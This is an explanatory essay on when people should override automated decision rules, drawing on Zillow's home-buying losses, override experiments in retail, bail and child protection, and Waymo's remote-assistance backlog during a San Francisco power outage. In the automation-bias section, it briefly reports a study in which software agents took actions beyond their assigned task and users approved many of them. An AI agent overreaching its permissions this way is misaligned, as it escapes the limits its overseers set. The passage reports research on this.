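Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers, which grew rapidly while the outcomes of its purchases arrived late. It bought homes, repaired them and resold them, hoping to earn money from fees. It aimed to keep the result on each home within 2 per cent of break-even.

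The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed by investors who later sued Zillow, describes how the company priced homes. An offer usually started from the Zestimate, Zillow's computer estimate of a home's current value. Human pricing experts adjusted it, and other models forecast how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change by then. After an inspection, Zillow subtracted the cost of repairs. In February 2021, it began using the Zestimate itself as the initial offer on some homes. The investors alleged that this removed the pricing expert from the process, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's summary in *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022).

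US house prices rose nearly 20 per cent in the year to August 2021, the largest rise in the history of the Case-Shiller index, as Carlson (2021) noted in *What the rest of us can learn from Zillow's real estate stumbles*. Zillow's forecasts were too low at first, and it made 6.7 per cent per home before interest in the last quarter of 2020 and 5.5 per cent in the first quarter of 2021, both far outside the 2 per cent band. Its low offers also meant that it bought fewer homes than planned. In May, the finance chief told investors that the company was still refining its models to catch up with rising prices.

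Zillow therefore noticed this first change from its own errors. The investors allege that Zillow then added "overlays", automatic increases on top of the calculated price. A former data scientist said these averaged about 4 per cent from around the start of June and totalled 7 to 8 per cent by July. Purchases rose from 3,805 homes in the second quarter to 9,680 in the third.

By then the market was cooling. In *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, Kahn (2021) reports that annual growth in sales of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000 peaked at 48 per cent in May and later fell to about 3 per cent. Those figures count sales rather than measure prices, but Zillow could lose money even if prices only rose more slowly than it expected. In October it still forecast that US home values would rise 11.7 per cent over the next year (Morris, 2021). Over four months,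 a home gains 6.3 per cent in value if prices grow at 20 per cent a year, and 3.8 per cent if they grow at 11.7 per cent. A buyer who expected the faster growth and got the slower would miss by 2.5 percentage points, more than the whole band allowed.

The overlays mattered more. Zillow made 5.8 per cent per home in the second quarter, so paying 7 or 8 per cent more because of the overlays would have caused a loss of 1 or 2 per cent even if the boom had continued. Kahn reports that the company expected to lose 5 to 7 per cent on the homes it held or had agreed to buy. By this rough estimate, the overlays explain part of that loss, and slower price growth and delays in selling could explain the rest.

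Zillow got few resale results in time to correct its offers. It sold 3,032 homes in the third quarter, Michigan Public (2021) reported. It was buying about 3,200 a month, so if a home took four months to resell, Zillow would buy nearly 13,000 before it knew the result on the first. At its first-quarter pace, it would have bought about 2,500 in that time.

Zillow also had a check that did not depend on its own resales. In early 2021 its executives said that when owners turned down an offer, their homes sold elsewhere for almost exactly the amount offered. This check shows outcomes that a lender never sees, but only for homes Zillow did not buy. If owners tended to accept offers that were too high and refuse ones that were too low, Zillow overpaid for the homes it bought, even if the refused offers were accurate on average.

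The public learned of Zillow's trouble late. Bloomberg reported on 17 October that Zillow had paused new offers on homes, which the company blamed on a labour shortage (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). Zillow closed its home-buying business on 2 November. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

In its results that day, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and predicted another $240 million to $265 million in losses for the next quarter. The home-buying segment lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter, and the company planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. The predictions proved somewhat too pessimistic, since Zillow (2022) later told shareholders that it was selling the homes faster and on better terms than projected.

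According to the complaint, a former analyst said he could change other values in the pricing spreadsheet but not the overlay. He recalled pricing one home at $800,000 and seeing the system add $75,000. When he and his colleagues objected, the machine learning team replied that the system was working correctly. He also said the overlay applied to about a tenth of offers at first and to 90 per cent by September. Needing to correct so many offers is a sign that the underlying model no longer fits.

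These are one side's allegations, and the former employees disagree about what the overlay was. The analyst thought it reflected the machine learning team's forecast of prices two or three months ahead. The data scientist described it as a decision by managers who wanted to take more risk. If the analyst is right, a model misjudged the market, but if the data scientist is right, managers overrode the model in the wrong direction and left their analysts unable to reverse it.

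Zillow disputes the investors' case. It told the Supreme Court in its *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026) that its pricing models had improved, but not enough to make the business viable. In October 2026, the company agreed to end the suit with a payment of $212.5 million, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M*. A court must still approve the settlement, and no trial has tested the allegations.

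### Choosing a response

Retraining the model after detecting a change requires outcomes from the new conditions. In July 2021, for example, Zillow had few resale prices for homes it had bought in June. A model trained on the last twelve months also gives the newest month only a twelfth of the weight. Training on that month alone makes the model more current but its estimates noisier, because it has less data. If the only change is that fraud has become rarer, dividing the odds by 11 is quicker than retraining and needs no new outcomes.

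Raising the escalation threshold takes effect immediately, but it helps only if the model is still less confident about the risky cases. If the card company raises its threshold from 85 to 95 per cent, all 180 purchases that the model would refuse go to a person. That is the right remedy when fraud becomes rarer, because more than half of those customers are honest. When fraudsters avoid the signal, the higher threshold misses the 910 frauds that the model approves at 98 per cent confidence. To catch them, the company would have to phone customers about every one of the 10,000 purchases, which would take more than 800 hours at five minutes a call. A change that affects most cases at once, such as the San Francisco power cut that left robotaxis facing dark traffic lights, can overwhelm the people who handle escalations.

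A simpler rule gives up some accuracy in normal conditions but relies on fewer estimates. A home buyer could stop forecasting and offer 5 per cent less than similar homes sold for last month. Fewer owners would accept, but a small mistake about future prices would no longer cause a loss. The bolt plant follows this kind of rule when it sends every suspect lot for rework, which stays cheap even when the press tool starts to drift more often.

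Suspending the rule prevents new mistakes but doesn't cancel commitments already made. Zillow announced the pause in October 2021 but still bought 8,594 homes in the last quarter of that year, according to the investors' complaint. It had already signed the contracts. Nearly half of the losses it forecast on 2 November would come mainly from homes it had yet to buy.

Whether to suspend a rule depends on the cost of stopping and the chance that the alarm is genuine. If a pause costs $5,000 a day and a faulty rule would lose $40,000 a day, pausing is worthwhile when that chance is above 5,000 ÷ 40,000, or 12.5 per cent. An alarm that is usually false can therefore justify a short pause, but a long one is harder to justify because the costs mount while staff investigate. The owner can also reduce the number of decisions the rule makes. For example, a company that buys homes can halve its exposure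 by making half as many offers while it waits for resale prices.

Before restoring a retrained model, the owner can have it score new cases in the background while people or a simpler rule make the decisions. This test must run at least until the outcomes of those cases are known. The card company would wait about a month. Zillow would have needed up to six months, because it had to predict prices three to six months ahead, according to a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire.

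## Do people's overrides improve on the rule?

*Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the American psychologist Paul Meehl, contains the best-known argument for letting a person overrule a formula. Suppose a formula based on a professor's age, subject and personality gives a 90 per cent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, nobody sensible would stay with the formula. Broken legs are so rare that the formula's builders may not have had one in their data, but a person knows without such data that someone with a newly broken leg will probably stay at home.

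Meehl also warned, in a 1989 paper with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, that experts who are free to depart from a formula do so too often and make more wrong corrections than right ones.

How many mistakes can a person afford? Suppose the formula answers yes-or-no questions, and she reverses its answer whenever she thinks she has found a broken leg. Each real one turns a wrong answer into a right one. Each false one reverses an answer that is right with probability a, which on average loses a − (1 − a) right answers. With r real broken legs and f false ones, the number of right answers changes by

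r − f × (2a − 1).

The same habit of overriding a formula can do harm in normal times and help after conditions change. Suppose someone reverses a formula's yes-or-no answer whenever she spots a "broken leg", a fact that seems to make that answer wrong. The formula is wrong when the broken leg is real and as accurate as usual when it is false. If the formula is right 90 per cent of the time, ten real broken legs make up for 12 false ones, but with 40 false ones she gets 22 more answers wrong than the formula alone. If the formula's accuracy falls to 60 per cent, the same ten real and 40 false ones mean she gets two more answers right than the formula.

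### Overrides in shops and vending machines

Retailers can measure the effect of overrides directly by letting some stand, blocking others and comparing the results. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, ran such an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall, lowering it for mature and declining products but raising it for products in the growth stage of their life cycle. This pattern makes sense because the tool has years of steady sales to learn from when a part fits a 15-year-old car, but a part for a new model has few past sales, and they tend to underestimate next month's. A merchant may also have heard from a supplier how many of the new cars are on the road.

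In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether limiting workers' overrides could prevent the bad ones while keeping the good ones. They worked with a Chinese vending company, with more than 59,000 machines and 4,000 products, that uses an algorithm to decide how much of each product to restock. They randomly assigned 553 workers to have no override rights, unlimited rights, or the right to reduce the quantity of at most two products per machine.

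| Override rights | Change in stock | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| None | (comparison group) | (comparison group) |
| Unlimited | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| At most two reductions per machine | −1.28% | No harm |

The workers with a limit achieved about two thirds of the stock reduction without losing sales. For a machine that holds $1,000 of stock and sells $1,000 a week, removing the limit would achieve the remaining third by freeing another $6.70 of stock once, but it would lose $11.90 of sales every week. At a profit margin of 20 per cent, that is $2.38 of lost profit a week, so the total loss would exceed the money freed within three weeks.

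Zhao and colleagues found that workers with a limit on overrides made better choices about which products to override. The limit makes them rank their doubts. Similarly, an engineer with time for only eight reviews should start with the lots where a review gains most. The gains in the study were largest for experienced workers, products with high incentives, and products in their growth stage.

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, restricted overrides differently. Managers could propose as many as they liked, and the company blocked some of them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and two experiments on it. Each week, an algorithm forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 discount levels, and picks a discount between zero and 70 per cent. Managers who specialise in a category, such as men's outdoor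 sportswear, can replace this with a deeper discount, which then applies in every country, even where the product is selling well. These overrides covered about 7 per cent of daily prices and 15 per cent of revenue.

The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered nearly 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the commercial risk, the researchers included only the worst half of overrides, ranked by comparing Zalando's own forecasts of the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's. They then blocked the overrides for randomly chosen groups of similar products, without telling the managers. Blocking raised prices by about 30 per cent, cut revenue by 60 per cent and increased profit by 237 per cent. The profit increase is a percentage of a small total, because with the overrides in place one half of these products would have made a profit and the other half a loss.

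The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group, good or bad. For products with an override, the results were:

| Overrides, by forecast quality | Effect of blocking on revenue | Effect of blocking on profit |
|---|---|---|
| All | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Worse half | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
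| Better half | −51% | −32% |

Blocking every override therefore reduced Zalando's revenue but had no clear effect on profit. Together, the two experiments suggest that it is better to allow the better half of the overrides and block the rest, although the second experiment was too small to confirm the gain from blocking the worse half. Neither experiment ran long enough to show what happened to the clothes that went unsold at the higher prices.

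The forecasts behind the algorithm's prices can also identify when a manager's price is better. Huelden and colleagues think the algorithm does not choose those better prices itself because Zalando imposes limits, such as a maximum weekly price change, to prevent drastic steps based on an uncertain forecast. Managers may go beyond those limits. The experiments did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a good override sets a price that the algorithm was not allowed to choose, and the manager's knowledge of fashion makes that price safer to use.

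The filter would work less well after a sudden change. If demand for a fashion collapses while the forecast is still high, the filter will classify the managers' discounts as mistakes and block the corrections that Zalando needs most.

### Judges and bail

Judges' overrides are hard to evaluate because no one can observe whether a defendant kept in jail would have come back for trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this problem in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States.

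Bail judges there may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new offence. They receive a report with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. In 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, they overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, however many people the judge chooses to release.

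Some of the people with low scores were in jail, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. Suppose Judge A releases 80 per cent of the low-scoring defendants, and 11 per cent of those she releases commit misconduct. Judge B releases 90 per cent, with a misconduct rate of 12 per cent. Cases are in effect assigned to judges at random, once the time and shift are taken into account, so both judges face the same mix of people. A line through these two points gives a misconduct rate of 13 per cent for a judge or an algorithm that releases the whole group. The researchers drew such lines through the results of 62 judges, for a range of cut-off scores. Many judges released nearly all the low-scoring defendants, so the lines did not have to extend far.

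About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 per cent did worse than releasing people at random. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm at the same release rate. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, of whom 15.9 per cent committed misconduct. If everyone had been released, an estimated 14.7 per cent would have done so. These figures imply that roughly 9 per cent of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, though the margin of error is wide. The judges therefore seem to have detained people who were on average less risky than those they released.

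The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they probably did better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail, even though that case had almost no bearing on the defendant in front of them.

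These results depend on misconduct being the right measure. A judge who releases a mother because her children have nobody else may do worse on this measure for a reason many people would respect, though the law in this city does not let judges consider it. The researchers repeated the analysis with violent offences alone and with each offence weighted by its cost to society, and the results changed little.

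### Child protection

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a county in Colorado where teams of about five social workers decide each weekday morning which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams visit about 30 per cent of families, and the agency may never learn what happened to the children in the others. To find the missing outcomes, the researchers used hospital records from the whole state. These cover children whether or not a social worker visited, but they miss any harm that never led to a hospital visit.

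In the trial, an algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. The researchers let the teams see the scores for a randomly chosen group of families, and followed 4,681 children. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower when the teams could see the score. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which was barely statistically significant.

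The teams achieved this by choosing better within each level of risk, without making more visits or visiting high-scoring children more often. When teams had seen the score, children in the families they decided not to visit came to less harm, and investigators found injuries in 11 per cent of the cases they did visit, compared with 6 per cent when teams had not seen it.

The score summarised the family's past records but left out the new allegation, because the text of new reports never reached the state's servers. The team had heard the allegation read aloud. So a child with no record and a clear allegation of sexual abuse gets a low score, even though state law requires an investigation. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with the score spent more of their discussion on who had custody and what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of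 piecing together the family's history, so they could attend to the new report.

People made the final decision in both groups, so the trial measured the benefit of giving people a score and did not compare their overrides with the score alone. Legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided. Grimon and Mills instead used their data to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, and concluded that people with the score would probably have done better.

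Social workers also provide the closest evidence on what people do when a rule goes wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call screeners at a child-maltreatment hotline whose tool sometimes displayed a wrong score. The screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could do this because they had information of their own, which the engineer at the bolt plant lacks when reading a worn gauge's figures off a screen.

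### Too little trust and too much

Angelova's judges and the hotline screeners had similar powers but used them differently. Psychologists have described two opposite errors that can spoil an override.

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to abandon a rule after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is still better than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in a 2015 paper. In one of their experiments, people forecast how well business students would do and chose whether to base their bonus on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. The model was more accurate, but people who had seen its forecasts and mistakes chose it less often than people who had not.

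Whether an error should reduce trust in the rule depends on the pattern of errors. If the bolt plant's errors are independent and average one a day, two or more will occur on about one day in four, so an engineer who starts overruling the computer after the second error in a day is reacting to chance. A fifth error that day would give her good reason to suspect the gauge.

Overrides that look like distrust of a tool can come from habit. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied the fashion chain Zara, which introduced a tool to recommend prices in clearance sales. The tool had increased revenue by almost 6 per cent in a pilot test, but managers often ignored it after the full launch in 2010. They continued to set prices as they had before, by watching how soon the stock would run out. In countries where Zara owned the shops, each extra week of stock made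 managers 2.3 per cent more likely to depart from the recommendation, although the tool already accounted for stock.

The opposite error is *automation bias*, uncritically accepting what a system proposes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could approve or refuse a software agent's actions with a click. Some of the actions went beyond the agent's task. People in the human-in-the-loop group approved 40 per cent of the overreaching actions they were shown, while those who had written their own permission policies approved 67 per cent of the ones that still reached them. The experiment does not show how many people noticed the overreach and approved it anyway.

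A system can also influence people by adding a recommendation to a prediction they already have. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the predictions had not changed, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on the system's advice may expect less blame if the release goes badly. That would be a calculated choice, so reminding her to think harder would not change it.

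The same people can err both by overriding an algorithm and by deferring to it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a review of the evidence, concludes that public servants and laypeople tend to override algorithms in harmful ways, and also defer to them and focus on the factors they highlight. It finds that explaining the algorithm to them does not generally help. Grimon and Mills's social workers also shifted their attention when they saw a score, but towards information that the score did not include. They knew what information the score used, and their training included examples in which following it would have been wrong.

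A third error requires neither too much trust nor too little. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model people who count the same evidence twice. Suppose half of the lots that reach the bolt plant's engineer have cracks. The model examines a photograph and reports an 80 per cent chance of cracks, or odds of 4 to 1. She looks at the same photograph and also arrives at 4 to 1. If she treats these as two separate pieces of evidence, she multiplies them:

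4 × 4 = 16,

or odds of 16 to 1, which is 94 per cent. The right figure is still 80 per cent, because there is only one photograph. If the plant requires a full measurement whenever the chance is below 85 per cent, she will skip it. Had she examined the bolts through a magnifying glass instead, her evidence might have been separate and 94 per cent about right.

In the model, the effect of advice depends on how much of its evidence the person already has. With little overlap, advice helps even people who count the shared evidence twice. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak system makes their decisions worse, and only advice from a strong system makes up for the double counting. With high overlap, giving advice is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the machine should decide alone. Amin and colleagues derived these results mathematically and did not test them on people.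 The results suggest that one reason the hotline screeners could catch wrong scores is that much of what they knew came from the call.

### Where the rule has little data

The retail results suggest that overrides help most where the rule has little relevant data. Overrides did best on growth-stage products in both the car-parts and the vending experiments, which took place in different countries and concerned different decisions.

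A further study had similar results. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a car-parts retailer where a model chooses which parts to stock in thousands of shops and a handful of managers may override it. An average shop has room for about 25,000 of the nearly half a million parts the retailer offers. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, apparently a summary of the same study, reports that managers improved forecasts when past data were limited or the environment was uncertain. They made forecasts worse when they were under pressure from stakeholders or their incentives conflicted with the company's. The study used the company's records and did not assign override rights at random, so managers may have overridden the model where they already expected to do well.

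Other evidence complicates the idea that scarce data is enough to make people valuable. Chicago Booth reports on a comparison at Tmall, an online shop owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, where algorithms placed the orders and nobody could override them. The algorithms were best at managing slow-moving goods, such as toilet brushes, which let human buyers concentrate on fast-moving ones, such as toilet paper. Slow-moving goods provide few sales to learn from, so if the idea were right, people should have managed them better than the algorithms did.

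The toilet brush and the new car part differ in two ways. Sales of toilet brushes are low but steady, so past figures remain a fair guide, while sales of the new part are rising, so past figures are too low. A buyer is also unlikely to know anything about next month's demand for toilet brushes beyond what the sales figures show. When a rule lacks relevant information, a person can improve on it only if she has such information herself. Zalando's data are also sparse for most products, yet many of its managers' overrides lost money.

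This matters for changed conditions, because a change leaves a rule with few relevant cases however many it has in total. The studies differ in how much they can say about it:

| Study | Had conditions moved away from the rule's data? |
|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | The tool displayed some wrong scores, so the rule had failed in those cases |
| Kesavan and Kushwaha; Zhao and colleagues | Yes for growth-stage products, gradually; less so for mature ones |
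| Grimon and Mills | The model learned from reports made in 2010–2014 and the trial began in 2020, but the score still predicted harm |
| Huelden and colleagues | Each experiment lasted about two weeks, and the algorithm updated its prices throughout |
| Angelova and colleagues | Little sign of it; the data stop in March 2020 |

The bail data stop there because the pandemic ended the in-person interviews the risk assessment relied on, and the city suspended the tool. Nobody can tell from this study whether the judges who did worse than the algorithm in normal times would have done better that spring. None of the experiments in the table gave people different override rights before and after a sudden change. The case for overrides during such a change therefore rests on evidence from the hotline screeners and growth-stage products, and on the broken-leg arithmetic.

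### Designing the right to override

A company that decides to allow overrides still has to choose how many, on which cases and by whom.

The vending experiment is good evidence for limiting the number of overrides, at least in ordinary conditions. But if a school next to a vending machine closes for the summer, the machine needs less of all 40 of its products, and the worker may reduce only two. A company could let workers exceed the limit if they report that the site has changed. It could also track how many workers reach the limit. If that share is usually one in ten and rises to six in ten within a week, the algorithm is probably wrong about something the workers can see. The spread of Zillow's automatic price increases may have been a similar warning.

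Selecting by product is often easier than selecting by person, since a retailer usually knows which products are new. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) proposes that buyers at the retailer in Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment choose which products to stock, and that the algorithm distribute them among the shops. The buyers could then use what they know about a product's prospects without having to set thousands of quantities that the algorithm can calculate better.

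Selecting by person could gain a lot where skill varies as much as it did among the judges, but a single record is a noisy guide. The average judge in Angelova and colleagues' data had about 610 cases and released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate of 16 per cent, the standard error on her rate is

√(0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 500) = 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points, and the average gap between judge and algorithm was only 2.4. The researchers accordingly say that most of their estimates for single judges are too imprecise to rely on. Across the group, past results did predict later ones. Judges whose early cases suggested that they were one point worse than the algorithm turned out 0.69 points worse in their later cases. Their CVs were of little use. Years of experience, a law degree and political party made no significant difference, and only a past career in law enforcement predicted poorer overrides.

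The bolt plant would find it even harder to tell from its record whether overrides improve on the rule. If its engineer overrides one lot a week and is right 60 per cent of the time, her success rate over a year's 50 overrides has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the record hardly distinguishes her from someone who tosses a coin. But unlike the court, the plant can check whether each override was right by measuring every bolt in the lot, even when she wants to scrap it.

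Zhao and colleagues combined the two kinds of selection in a simulation based on a model of the workers' behaviour. A personalised policy, with override rights fitted to the case, raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1 per cent. The company had not yet tried the policy in the field. Taking override rights away from people who use them badly also leaves those people with less practice for when the algorithm fails.

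Many organisations ask people to record a reason for each override. None of these experiments randomly assigned who had to give reasons, so the effect on decision quality is unknown. The bail study is weak evidence that written reasons can contain useful information. Court officers could note aggravating factors that the algorithm ignored, such as a threat to a witness, and could recommend an override with a supervisor's approval. Those factors predicted misconduct well, but the weaker judges gave them too little weight.

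The reasons people give for overrides also help developers repair the rule. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite several cases in which developers improved an algorithm after finding out why its users departed from it, for instance because it left out a cost that mattered to them. If the bolt plant's engineer writes "new coating" beside nine overrides in two weeks, the note explains the disagreements, and someone should retrain the model on photographs of coated bolts.

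Feedback helps if people can interpret it. Zara first showed managers, on their screens, the revenue figure that the tool was designed to maximise, and this had no significant effect. It then added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad. With both changes in place, the share of recommendations that managers of franchised shops followed rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4 per cent, and revenue also rose.

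Public pressure worked less well on judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They soon went back to their earlier behavior, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed while they were following the recommendations more often. The election gave judges a reason to follow the algorithm but no information about which overrides had been mistakes.

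People may also follow a rule more willingly if it uses what they know. HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, summarises a field experiment in which researchers gave workers who stock drinks machines in Japan an algorithm's advice on which products to offer. The workers earned more if sales rose, but they ignored the advice, mainly because of the extra work, and the best performers were the most likely to ignore it. When the researchers then asked workers to predict the sales of new products and used these predictions as the algorithm's starting values, some workers followed the advice, and the best performers were the most likely to do so. An algorithm has the least data on new products, so the workers' predictions filled a gap before anyone needed to override it.

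## What happens when too many cases reach people at once?

A person can improve on a rule only if she has time to look at the case. The bolt plant's engineer gets about two calls a day, so a second call rarely comes while she is busy with the first. But at a company that runs thousands of driverless taxis, a single event can trigger requests for help from hundreds of cars within minutes.

### How a robotaxi asks for help

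A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. When its software cannot resolve a situation, it can send a question to *remote assistance*, a team of workers at screens elsewhere. A worker answers the question or suggests a route. The software keeps control of the steering and brakes, so the worker does not have to take over suddenly, unlike an airline pilot, who may have to when an autopilot disconnects.

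The largest published set of figures concerns Waymo, a division of Alphabet. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its workers respond to requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and the car may use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 workers were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

A message takes a median of about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a worker in the United States, and about 250 milliseconds if the worker is abroad. A car moving at 25 miles an hour covers 1.7 metres in the first case and 2.8 metres in the second. Neither delay matters much for a car that has stopped to wait, because the worker needs far longer to read the question and study the scene.

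*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that remote assistance practices vary across seven companies. Tesla's workers can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo is the only company that employs workers overseas, and they make up half its team. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether 70 workers are enough.

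### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where they stop and then cross in turn. In some cases they also sent a worker a request to confirm that crossing was safe, and waited at the junction for a reply. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first account of the outage, explains that the company introduced this check out of caution early in its deployment. The check had worked in smaller outages.

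Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service, give most of the timings. One is from Waymo (2026). The other is the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's emergency services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
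| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire off Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
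| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher who wants that car moved is still on hold with Waymo |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about stuck cars |

The backlog explains why the later blockages were hard to clear, but it can't explain every blockage, because the car at the substation was in the way nearly three hours before the surge in requests. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. A dispatcher who knew which car was blocking a fire engine might still be unable to reach anyone who could move it.

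The mayor eventually bypassed the hotline. The trade magazine Mass Transit reports that he texted Waymo at 5:46 pm about the car on Grant Avenue and sent five messages in three hours. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor, according to SFMTA.

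The number of cars that stalled is unclear. Waymo's filing shows that 829 cars were in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 pm, and that there were 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in those hours, about two per car. SFCTA's figure of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" therefore counts stops, not cars. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve a car in at least 63 cases.

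The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The city believes it missed many more incidents because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

### Working out the queue

*Reviewer capacity* is the number of escalated cases that the available people can handle in a given time. If an answer takes 30 seconds, which is an assumption, 70 workers can give

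70 × 2 = 140 answers a minute.

If 1,500 requests arrived at once, the workers would need about 11 minutes to clear them at 140 a minute. A more realistic worst case is about six minutes, because Waymo had at most 829 cars in the area and a waiting car needs only one answer at a time.

Clearing the queue once does not end the problem, because each car then drives on to the next dark signal and may ask again. Let N cars each drive for t minutes between requests, and let w be the time from a request to its answer. Each car sends one request every t + w minutes, so the workers receive N ÷ (t + w) requests a minute. They cannot answer more than their capacity c, and so

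w ≥ N ÷ c − t.

Take 800 cars that meet a dark signal after every two minutes of driving. What happens next depends heavily on how often they ask:

| Share of dark signals at which a car asks | Requests per minute if nobody had to queue | Time from request to answer | Cars standing at signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39 | 30 seconds | 20 |
| 25% | 94 | 30 seconds | 47 |
| 50% | 178 | 1.7 minutes | 240 |
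| 100% | 320 | 3.7 minutes | 520 |

As long as requests stay below 140 a minute, the workers keep up and the streets look normal. Above that, the queue grows until so many cars are standing still that the fleet cannot send requests any faster. Doubling the share from 25 to 50 per cent therefore raises the number of standing cars fivefold. This may be why the afternoon went well and the evening did not. The Voice of San Francisco, which covered a March 2026 hearing on the outage, reports that Waymo said its cars asked for more checks as they met more dark signals towards evening.

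Based on Waymo's figures, the real system appears to have been slower than this model. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if half of those crossings fell in the hour before the suspension, and every one needed an answer, requests would have come in at about 58 a minute. Seventy workers who needed 30 seconds each could have handled more than twice as many. The answers may have taken much longer, or fewer workers may have been free for San Francisco, since they also serve Waymo's other cities and the figure of 70 dates from two months later.

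The fault may also have been in how the system distributed the requests. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, raised this possibility soon after the outage in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He describes inadequate systems across the industry for sorting, queuing and reassigning requests, and warns that they can cause longer delays than a shortage of workers would. For example, if a car that gets no answer sends its request again and a second worker opens the same case, the duplicate takes time that another car needs. If half the cases were duplicates, the 70 workers would clear only 70 useful requests a minute.

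### Staffing for a normal day

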